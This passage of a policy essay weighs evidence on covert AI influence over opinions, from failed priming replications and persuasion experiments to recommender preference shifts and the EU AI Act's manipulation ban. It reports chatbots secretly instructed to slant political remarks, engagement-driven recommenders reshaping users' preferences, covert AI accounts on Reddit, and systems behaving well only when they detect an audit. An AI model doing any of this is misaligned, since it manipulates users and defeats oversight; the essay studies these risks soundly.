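The conclusion depends on all four. The more modest conclusion that AI could tip a close election depends only on the first two and on an effect that lasts until polling day.

### Which premises do the failures weaken?

The failed replications weaken the first premise most, but only some versions of it. Hidden outlines barely changed liking, unnoticed pairings had no clear effect in the surveillance task, and none of 52 attempts by independent teams to replicate social priming produced a significant effect in the original direction. Earlier experiments like these had made it seem established that people pick up preferences from things they don't notice, but it is no longer safe to assume this.

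The failed replications are weak evidence about people who read a slanted suggestion and fail to recognise its influence. Priming is the closest match, because the students who unscrambled sentences about old age could also read every word. But those words gave them no reason to walk slowly, whereas a suggestion about fracking can give a writer a reason to support fracking. The failures therefore reduce the worry about AI features that rely on stray cues, such as a flag in the corner of a chat window, much more than the worry about features that supply arguments. They are also a reason for some caution about the main autocomplete results, which still need independent replication.

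The second premise is about products, so no psychology replication can confirm or refute it. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports a supporting example from the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted.

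Unlike a canvassing chatbot, autocomplete and search summaries don't have to interrupt people, because they appear while someone is already writing or reading about the subject. In the 2023 experiment, slanted suggestions were on screen for nearly half of the writing time. The second premise is therefore plausible for features built into a task, but much less so for passing remarks about subjects that users rarely raise.

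The flag study is the main failed finding that bears on the third premise, because it claimed an effect eight months after a single glimpse. Most of the other laboratory studies measured people within minutes, so they provide little evidence about duration either way. The best evidence is the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, in which the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each week, the share that survived from one week to the next was

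(0.101 / 0.168)^(1/3) ≈ 0.84.

At that rate about 0.04 should have remained after nine weeks, and the researchers measured 0.03.

Repeated exposure can make up for fading, but only to a point. If a slanted assistant adds an amount a every week and 84% of the running total survives to the next week, the total levels off at

a / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 6a.

A weekly gain of 0.01 standard deviations would therefore never add up to more than about 0.06. Three months after the person stopped using the assistant, about a tenth of that would be left. These estimates are generous, because they assume that exposure has as much effect in the fiftieth week as in the first, and the eight-week experiment found no sign of a build-up.

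Advertising research supports the same conclusion. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an experiment that showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had minimal impact, although their small effects on turnout were distinguishable from zero. Open conversations can have more durable effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a 2024 study in which talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The third premise is therefore doubtful mainly for slight influences, which are the ones people are least likely to notice.

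The fourth premise has the least support. The flag researchers came closest to testing it. They reported that photographs containing flags made people's political beliefs more conservative in general, but that result did not replicate. The AI experiments measured attitudes to single issues such as fracking or basic income. Simon and Altay point out that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If a changed belief often fails to change even a related attitude, we should not assume that a changed attitude will change a value. But hardly anyone has tested this premise, so the lack of evidence does not show that it is false.

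### No effect found, or a small effect found?

People describe very different results as "failed to replicate". The second attempt to reproduce the thirst effect did not find one, but it could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points.

To show that an effect is small, a study needs an estimate close to zero with a narrow margin of error. The independent priming replications meet this standard, because the confidence interval for their average effect stopped at 0.03. That average could still hide a few real effects, but it leaves little room for effects as large as those in the original papers. The results from the surveillance task are less precise. Under the three stricter rules that Moran and colleagues had set in advance, an effect of up to 0.13 remains possible. A later rule from Kurdi and colleagues, which excluded anyone who counted as aware under any of the others, lowers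 that limit to 0.10. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, an effect of up to about 0.07 remains possible.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, so researchers can't recruit enough participants to rule out very small effects. Psychologists usually ignore these, because an effect of 0.03 tells them little about how the mind works, but it could still matter to someone who wants to influence an election.

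### From standard deviations to votes

Suppose opinions on a referendum follow a bell curve, with half of voters on each side of the line between no and yes. At its centre, the curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If everyone moves slightly towards yes by s standard deviations, the share who cross the line is the width of the move times the height of the curve:

change in vote share ≈ 0.4 × s.

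The 0.034 effect from the eight-week experiment converts to 1.4 percentage points, which would turn a 50–50 split into 51.4–48.6. When Velez and colleagues counted yes-or-no answers directly, they found a 1-point shift, with a margin of error that included zero. But the rule is rough, since it predicts a shift of about 14 points for their overt conversation and they measured 21, perhaps because more people were close to the line between yes and no than a bell curve implies.

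An effect of 0.10 would move about 4 people in 100, and one of 0.13 about 5. These figures are only upper bounds from the surveillance experiment, which could not rule out effects that large on people's preferences among unfamiliar Pokémon. Nobody has shown that unnoticed pairings change political opinions, so neither figure can simply be applied to an election.

The estimate of 1.4 points would also change in a real campaign:

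- If the vote is not close, fewer people are near the line. At 70–30 the multiplier falls from 0.4 to 0.35, and at 90–10 to 0.18.
- If voters form two firm camps with few people in between, the multiplier is lower than 0.4 even when the vote is evenly split.
- If only 30% of voters use the slanted assistant, the effect on the result falls from 1.4 points to about 0.4.
- The experiment argued against each person's existing view, so many of its effects would have cancelled out in a vote. A company that wanted basic income would argue for it with everyone. People who had opposed basic income moved by 0.057, more than the 0.022 among those who had supported it, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data.

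Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect to the effect campaign advertisements have on how favourably people view a candidate, and accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. A small effect is therefore good evidence that AI will not win over a hostile electorate, but it is less reassuring when the result is nearly tied.

Tadepalli looks for such effects in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect. But polls can miss by four points for other reasons, so this comparison cannot detect a one-point effect. AI-generated ads are also not a form of ambient influence.

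### What a platform can do that a laboratory cannot

The best argument for still worrying about AI despite the failed replications is that a platform can test thousands of versions of a message on its users and keep whatever works, while psychologists test only one or two.

Moran and colleagues calculated how many people a future surveillance-task experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. They got 547 people for an effect of 0.12, the largest of their four main estimates, and 8,723 for 0.03, the smallest. Both numbers follow closely from

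people needed ≈ 7.85 / g²

where 7.85 reflects the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power. A laboratory that could recruit 150 people would have a 31% chance of detecting the larger effect and a 6.5% chance of detecting the smaller one. An experiment that compares two separate groups needs about twice as many people in each group. Even so, a platform with a million users in each could detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations, or between one and two votes in a thousand.

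Detecting small differences also allows a platform to select among them. Suppose it writes 100 versions of a covert message. Their true effects average 0.034 and vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, a figure I have made up for the example because nobody has published the real one. The best of 100 typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so its effect would be about

0.034 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.084.

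With a million people per version, the platform would nearly always pick the best version or one very close to it. A laboratory with 1,000 people per version would often pick one that had scored well by chance, and the true effect of its choice would average only about 0.054. This is regression to the mean again, which larger samples reduce.

A platform can only select for what it can measure. It records clicks and purchases automatically, but it would need surveys to find out whether users' opinions had changed. Steering people towards a sponsored book is therefore much easier to optimise than steering them towards a tax policy.

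### Photographs altered by a machine

Some evidence suggests that a machine can find influences that a human designer would not have thought of. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used neural networks that label photographs. For each photograph, a computer worked out which tiny changes to the pixels would make the networks more confident that it showed, for example, a cat. The mildest version changed each pixel's red, green and blue levels by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. To most people, the altered photograph would look the same or slightly grainy.

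The researchers then showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed something other than a cat, such as an omelette. The computer had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards something else, such as "truck". With the mildest changes, the 389 participants chose the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (d = 0.18). A neural network not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes had larger effects on people, and the average across all four sizes was about six percentage points above chance.

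The result is more convincing than most in this field. Bias appeared for all four sets of images in each of three experiments of nearly 400 people. People also gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they weren't just picking the sharper picture.

But the choice in this experiment was very unusual. Nothing in the photograph itself helped people decide which omelette looked like a cat, so the faint signal did not have to compete with other cues. People made few mistakes when the researchers asked them what an altered photograph showed. The vote formula does not apply here either, because the d of 0.18 is based on the spread of people's average scores over many trials. The formula would turn that d into a shift of seven points, but the actual shift was two.

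Veerabadran and colleagues did not show that people could not see the changes, and they measured perception rather than preference. They leave open whether the technique could make a politician look more trustworthy. They argue that an effect too weak to matter for one person can still be reliable across a population, and that computers could produce such images in very large numbers. They also cite the priming literature as evidence that people respond to cues without knowing it. The failed replications remove most of that support, but the 52% figure does not depend on priming research because it comes from the team's own data.

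### Recommenders that gain by changing what people want

A platform might change its users' preferences without anyone intending it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied systems that choose what to show in a feed. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more content matches them or because people who hold them click more predictably. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period therefore gets more engagement if users shift towards those preferences.

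In their model, an arrow u represents what a user currently wants and another arrow x represents an item. The user's engagement with the item is

engagement = u · x.

If both arrows have length 1, this equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. At each step, the recommender offers a list and the user picks an item, usually one with high engagement. The user's preferences then move a little towards ones the user expects the recommender to satisfy.

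Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which is optimized for the user's immediate satisfaction, with one that plans ahead. They scored each simulated user's choices against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, the user's original preferences, and those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Same items, by original preferences | Same items, by preferences after random recommendations |
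|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss a company might be unwilling to accept.

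The simulation shows that such a system has an incentive to change people, but not whether it could. The simulated users' preferences changed because Carroll and colleagues programmed them to, using a model from economics. They also chose a set-up in which the incentive would have a visible effect, and say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The preferences in their study are closer to an appetite for certain content than to values.

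The model does not include hidden exposure, so failures to replicate subliminal effects do not count against it. Experiments on visible exposure are more relevant. In the largest of them, repetition raised liking by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This suggests that showing people more of something may change their preferences much more slowly than it changes those of simulated users.

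### Why sceptics are not persuaded by optimisation

The simplest objection is that optimisation cannot amplify an effect that does not exist. If all 100 versions of the covert message had a true effect of zero, the best-scoring version would too, and testing it on a million people would only make that clearer. The failed replications help the sceptic most here, because they suggest that a company searching among hidden words or unnoticed pairings would find little to select and would do better to improve arguments that people can read. The altered photographs are a reason not to take this too far, since they had an effect that few people would have expected.

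Another objection is that competing influences cancel out. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. The researchers who did the review also ran nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was again zero. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Part of the reason is probably that voters hear from both sides.

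Cancelling works best when there are many independent sources. If N equally popular sources each lean by 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction, their typical combined lean is

0.1 / √N.

That is 0.01 for 100 newspapers but about 0.06 for three AI assistants. If the assistants all lean the same way, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar text, their leanings do not cancel out.

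Sceptics also argue that settled views are hard to change. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday*, holds that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against people's interests, preferences or values. Simon, Altay and Mercier applied this to AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* and called fears about AI-generated misinformation overblown. In their later paper, Simon and Altay add that people do not automatically believe what they hear often. Repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more but Democrats believe them less, and repetition did not make statements seem truer when people distrusted the source.

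That protection depends on recognising a source as partisan. Voters know which side Trump is on, but most people who used a slanted writing assistant thought it was balanced. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives another reason why people might resist AI less than they resist each other. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, although an AI model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people see little point in arguing with an AI because they see its position as fixed. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they may argue harder about issues such as abortion.

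Conspiracy theories are a better test of settled views. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. AI can also increase such belief, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates. So a long conversation can change strong views. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was no smaller among people with stronger opinions on basic income, but it was so close to zero for everyone that a difference would have been hard to detect.

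### Who holds which view now

Simon is still sceptical, though he says that five years ago he would have doubted AI could become as persuasive as it has. He expects limited attention and stubborn existing views to hold back its influence for the foreseeable future. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he worries more that governments and the news media will lose people's trust by using AI carelessly. Tadepalli thinks experiments exaggerate AI's influence because participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views very firmly. But he deliberately leaves out AI that controls a platform's recommendations, the case Carroll and colleagues modelled.

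Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be less able to persuade people covertly than many fear, but that opportunities to do so will grow as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, judged in October 2026 that AI's skill at persuasion, broadly defined to include shaping preferences, was somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. This estimate is lower than the laboratory results suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little influence is visible in the world. In one exception, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts apparently did better than about 98% of human users. The readers did not know they were talking to an AI, but they had asked for arguments and could see them.

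Two months later, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch ranked AI manipulation among the most important dangers to prepare for. The two articles are compatible because the second is mainly about future systems. Linch expects AI to become much better at influence than any human, and fears that it could entrench preferences people would not have reached through careful reflection. Some leaders of AI companies have made similar predictions, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Tadepalli quotes as writing in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

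The failed replications are weak evidence against that prediction, because they tested a few fixed materials that psychologists had chosen by hand. But they remove one reason for believing it. If people readily picked up preferences from hidden words and unnoticed pairings, a more capable AI would have an obvious weakness to exploit. As things stand, it would have to find a different weakness, or rely on arguments and recommendations that people can see.

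## Should influence that people do not notice be restricted even if it is weak?

The European Union already bans some AI influence that people do not notice. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act prohibits "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" as well as manipulative and deceptive ones. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only to influence that distorts behaviour and causes serious harm, and many of the effects in the experiments were small.

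### What the AI Act prohibits

Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
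4. This causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define the three kinds of technique. The February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* define them but are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

The Commission's definition of a subliminal technique covers more than messages that people cannot consciously perceive. It includes techniques that can influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. One example is misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Under this definition, someone can be the target of a subliminal technique even if they read every word on the screen. Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues (2023)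 had proposed a very similar definition in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* because they thought the usual one was too narrow to cover the troubling things AI systems can do.

Manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting biases or personal weaknesses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a technique can be manipulative even if people know about it, provided they cannot resist it. Manipulation can also be unintended, since a model can learn it from its training data. However, the Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, but the Commission mostly excludes a model's ordinary factual mistakes.

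The third condition requires more than a "minor influence". An authority has to prove only that the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects, not that anyone's behaviour changed. This test comes from EU consumer law and has no fixed percentage.

For the fourth condition, the Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which wider harm to society may compound. It says authorities should consider how many people are affected and whether the effects accumulate, but that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". Apparently, a large audience can make a serious harm worse, but millions of trivial effects do not add up to a significant one. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

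### Has anyone enforced it?

The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left point (a) unchanged. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans apply from 2 December 2026.

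The rules for enforcing the bans in Article 5 did not apply until August 2026. The European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), noted in May a "lack of practical experience" with them, and member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. The "first enforcement test" in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had hacked outside organisations. So as of October, no authority seems to have used the ban on manipulation, and how the courts will interpret it is unknown.

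Older bans on subliminal messages are simpler. The EU's audiovisual media directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, whether or not they cause harm. Britain's Communications Act 2003 requires standards that stop broadcasters from using techniques that might influence people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". Such rules are a small burden even if hidden messages do not work, because broadcasters have no good reason to flash them. An AI writing assistant is different because it cannot work without choosing which words to suggest.

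### A hidden brand, a slanted suggestion and a political remark

Suppose a shopping app flashes the name of a drink for a few milliseconds before customers choose one, an autocomplete tool's suggestions favour one side on rent caps, and a chatbot has secret instructions to include remarks against a basic income. No authority has ruled on cases like these, so the answers below are only the most likely ones.

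| | Hidden brand name | Slanted autocomplete | Inserted political remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Yes, subliminal in any sense | Probably, if writers miss its effect on their opinions | Probably, because the instruction is secret |
| Objective of distorting behaviour | Yes, if someone added it to change purchases | Only if someone chose the slant, or the system pursues it as a goal | Arguably, with the instruction as evidence |
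| Effect of distorting behaviour | Doubtful, since the laboratory effect is unreliable | Possible, but the experiments measured opinions | Unlikely, since the measured effect was close to zero |
| Significant harm | No, for an ordinary drink | Hard to show | Hard to show |

In the first case, intent alone seems to be enough, because the third condition covers an objective *or* an effect. But the European Commission says there must always be a plausible link between the technique and its effect on behaviour, judged partly on existing scientific knowledge. A company could therefore cite failed replications and argue that its hidden messages do not work. It might not need that argument, since choosing iced tea over mineral water does little harm. The same flash in a television advert would break the audiovisual directive.

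Slanted autocomplete raises the question of what counts as a decision. The Commission includes how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Act also requires them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A changed vote would be much better evidence of that than a changed survey answer, which is weak evidence. Showing that each suggestion was true may not help a company, because under EU consumer law accurate information can still mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions.

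A secret political instruction makes the objective easier to prove than in either of the other cases, provided an authority can obtain it. But the effect may be too small, because a shift of about one percentage point after eight weeks sounds like the "minor influence" that the Commission excludes.

The size of an effect also limits what anyone can say about a particular person. If an influence pushes people in only one direction, the share of those making a choice who made it because of the influence is

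(rate with the influence − rate without it) / rate with the influence.

| Choice | Rate with the influence | Rate without it | Share who chose because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sponsored book from a chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 26.8% | 56% |
| Saying social media is good for society after using a favourable assistant | 45% | 35% | 22% |
| Supporting a policy after covert remarks (assuming 50% would have anyway) | 51% | 50% | 2% |

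Someone who picked a sponsored book can say that the chatbot probably caused the choice, but a voter who heard the covert remarks can't say the same about their vote, even if the remarks changed thousands of votes. Authorities don't have to trace the effect on each person, but they have to argue that the technique was likely to impair an average person's decision, and a 2% effect is weak support for that argument.

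The best evidence of distortion therefore comes from a case where the harm is trivial, in which someone might have ended up with a book they liked less than another. There is much less evidence where the stakes are higher, as in an election. Few of the influences in these experiments would meet both conditions.

Other laws cover some of what is left. EU consumer law prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchases. It does not require significant harm, so it is a better fit for the bookselling chatbot. No equally general law protects people's opinions. EU rules on political advertising require labels and restrict targeting, but it is unclear whether they would apply to a chatbot promoting its developer's opinions. The AI Act also lists systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which would add duties without banning them. The 2026 amendments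 postponed those duties until December 2027.

In its 2026 review, the European Commission considered a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas for political messaging but said they did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. It accepted that Article 5 might cover some political disinformation if all the conditions were met.

### Does a small effect make it acceptable?

The case for restricting even weak influence is that the way it works can wrong people, however little it changes. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. On their account, it wrongs people because they can no longer treat the resulting choice as fully their own. If that is right, a company cannot excuse itself by showing that it changed few minds. Similarly, an election official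 who alters one ballot in a landslide wrongs that voter even though the result is the same.

But the official did change the ballot, whereas a covert remark usually changes nothing. A slanted sentence also may not bypass anyone's judgement, since a writer who reads that rent caps reduce supply can ask whether it is true. The argument about bypassing judgement applies best to flashed words, which people cannot question because they do not notice them. However, flashed words are also the least worrying influence, because the evidence that they work is the weakest.

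Defenders of this view can answer that hidden influence is wrong because it misuses trust. Clients of a financial adviser who takes secret commissions would be right to feel cheated, because they thought the adviser was working for them. This is true even if each recommendation came with sound reasons and most clients would have bought the same funds anyway. A chatbot with secret instructions puts its users in the same position. This argument applies even when the effect is small and users can think for themselves. But it assumes that somebody chose to deceive them, so it gives no reason to object to a slant that a model picked up by accident.

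Others judge influence by its results. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and whichever dish comes first will sell better. If steering is unavoidable, they argue, it is better to steer people towards what they would want for themselves than to leave it to chance, and many people will never notice. A writing assistant also has to suggest something first. The European Commission says the ban would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the health benefits outweigh it.

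Critics reply that even if some influence is unavoidable, not every use of it is justified. The cafeteria must put something first, but it need not sell that spot to the highest bidder and tell customers that the order is random. Thaler and Sunstein partly agree, since they say that officials should not use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. A chatbot instructed never to reveal its position fails that test. The main disagreement is about the chatbot that helps a smoker quit. People who object to hidden influence as such would require the smoker's consent, while people who look only at results may consider helping someone quit to be enough.

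Judging influence by its results can justify restricting even weak influence, because tiny shifts can decide a close vote. Someone who takes this view would worry far more about a dominant chatbot than about a small one with the same instructions, because its total effect would be larger. They would also have reason to care about secrecy, because opponents cannot answer an argument they don't know about, and users who discover the hidden influence may stop trusting honest assistants too.

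Article 5 combines the two views. Its condition about technique reflects concern for autonomy, and its condition about harm reflects concern for results. Since both must hold, the ban is narrower than either view alone would support. It permits a secret attempt to change political opinions if the harm to each person is too small, and it does not add up small effects across a population.

### What would each remedy require?

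*Disclosure* is the least burdensome remedy, but it works only if users can act on what they learn. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI and mark AI-generated content, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These rules do nothing about a hidden slant. People in the eight-week experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and even telling writers that their autocomplete was biased did not reduce its effect.

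A useful disclosure would specify what to discount, such as the developer's instruction that the assistant argue for a basic income. Users would still need an alternative, such as a setting that turns the instruction off or a rival assistant without one. Even a disclosure that leaves the effect unchanged removes much of the deception, so it largely answers the complaint about secret commissions. But to someone who cares only about results, it is worthwhile only if it changes what users, journalists or competitors do next.

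Audits have a considerable advantage over complaints because they do not rely on users noticing anything. Anyone affected by a breach of the AI Act can complain to an authority, but people rarely complain about an influence they have missed. Auditors do need access, however. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines among the powers of national authorities. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the EU's own AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and access to them, and that the Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks the rules for these models address. But the office has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person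 team*.

An auditor could measure either what an assistant does to people or what it writes. Measuring its effect on people is slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, an experiment needs about

2 × 7.85 / 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people

in each of two groups. Reading the assistant's output is much easier. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 34 mentions. A careless auditor could still miss the pattern, because the assistant argued against each user's existing view. Pooled together, the remarks might look fairly balanced. The auditor would have to create test users with different opinions and compare what each of them was told.

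Audits would still have two problems. A system might behave well only when it recognises a test, which the European Commission gives as an example of a deceptive technique. Auditors also need a standard to compare the output with. They can compare a chatbot that promotes sponsored books with the same model without the sales instruction, but there is no agreed neutral assistant for the death penalty, and a government that defined one would gain its own means of influence. Auditors can partly avoid this by testing for consistency, such as whether the assistant helps writers on each side equally well. That would detect one-sided help without requiring auditors to decide which side is right, although some questions have better evidence on one side.

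A ban needs a definition that courts and companies can apply. A ban on messages too brief to see is easy to define but would prevent little of the influence in the AI experiments. A ban on everything whose effect people fail to recognise would cover default settings, background music and much ordinary advertising. The AI Act uses the broad definition but excludes most of what that definition covers by also requiring distortion and harm, which are hard to prove when effects are small.

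Lawmakers could instead ban the concealment. Companies could not secretly instruct an assistant to promote a product, a candidate or a policy to people who think it is simply helping them. An authority would need to see the instructions and the training records, but would not have to measure any change in behaviour. The ban would need exceptions, for example for security training that sends staff fake scam emails, which the Commission regards as harmless. It would also miss slants that nobody intended, so audits would still be necessary. But it would restrict very little that companies have a legitimate reason to do, which makes it easier to justify than a broad ban even if the effect on each user is close to zero.
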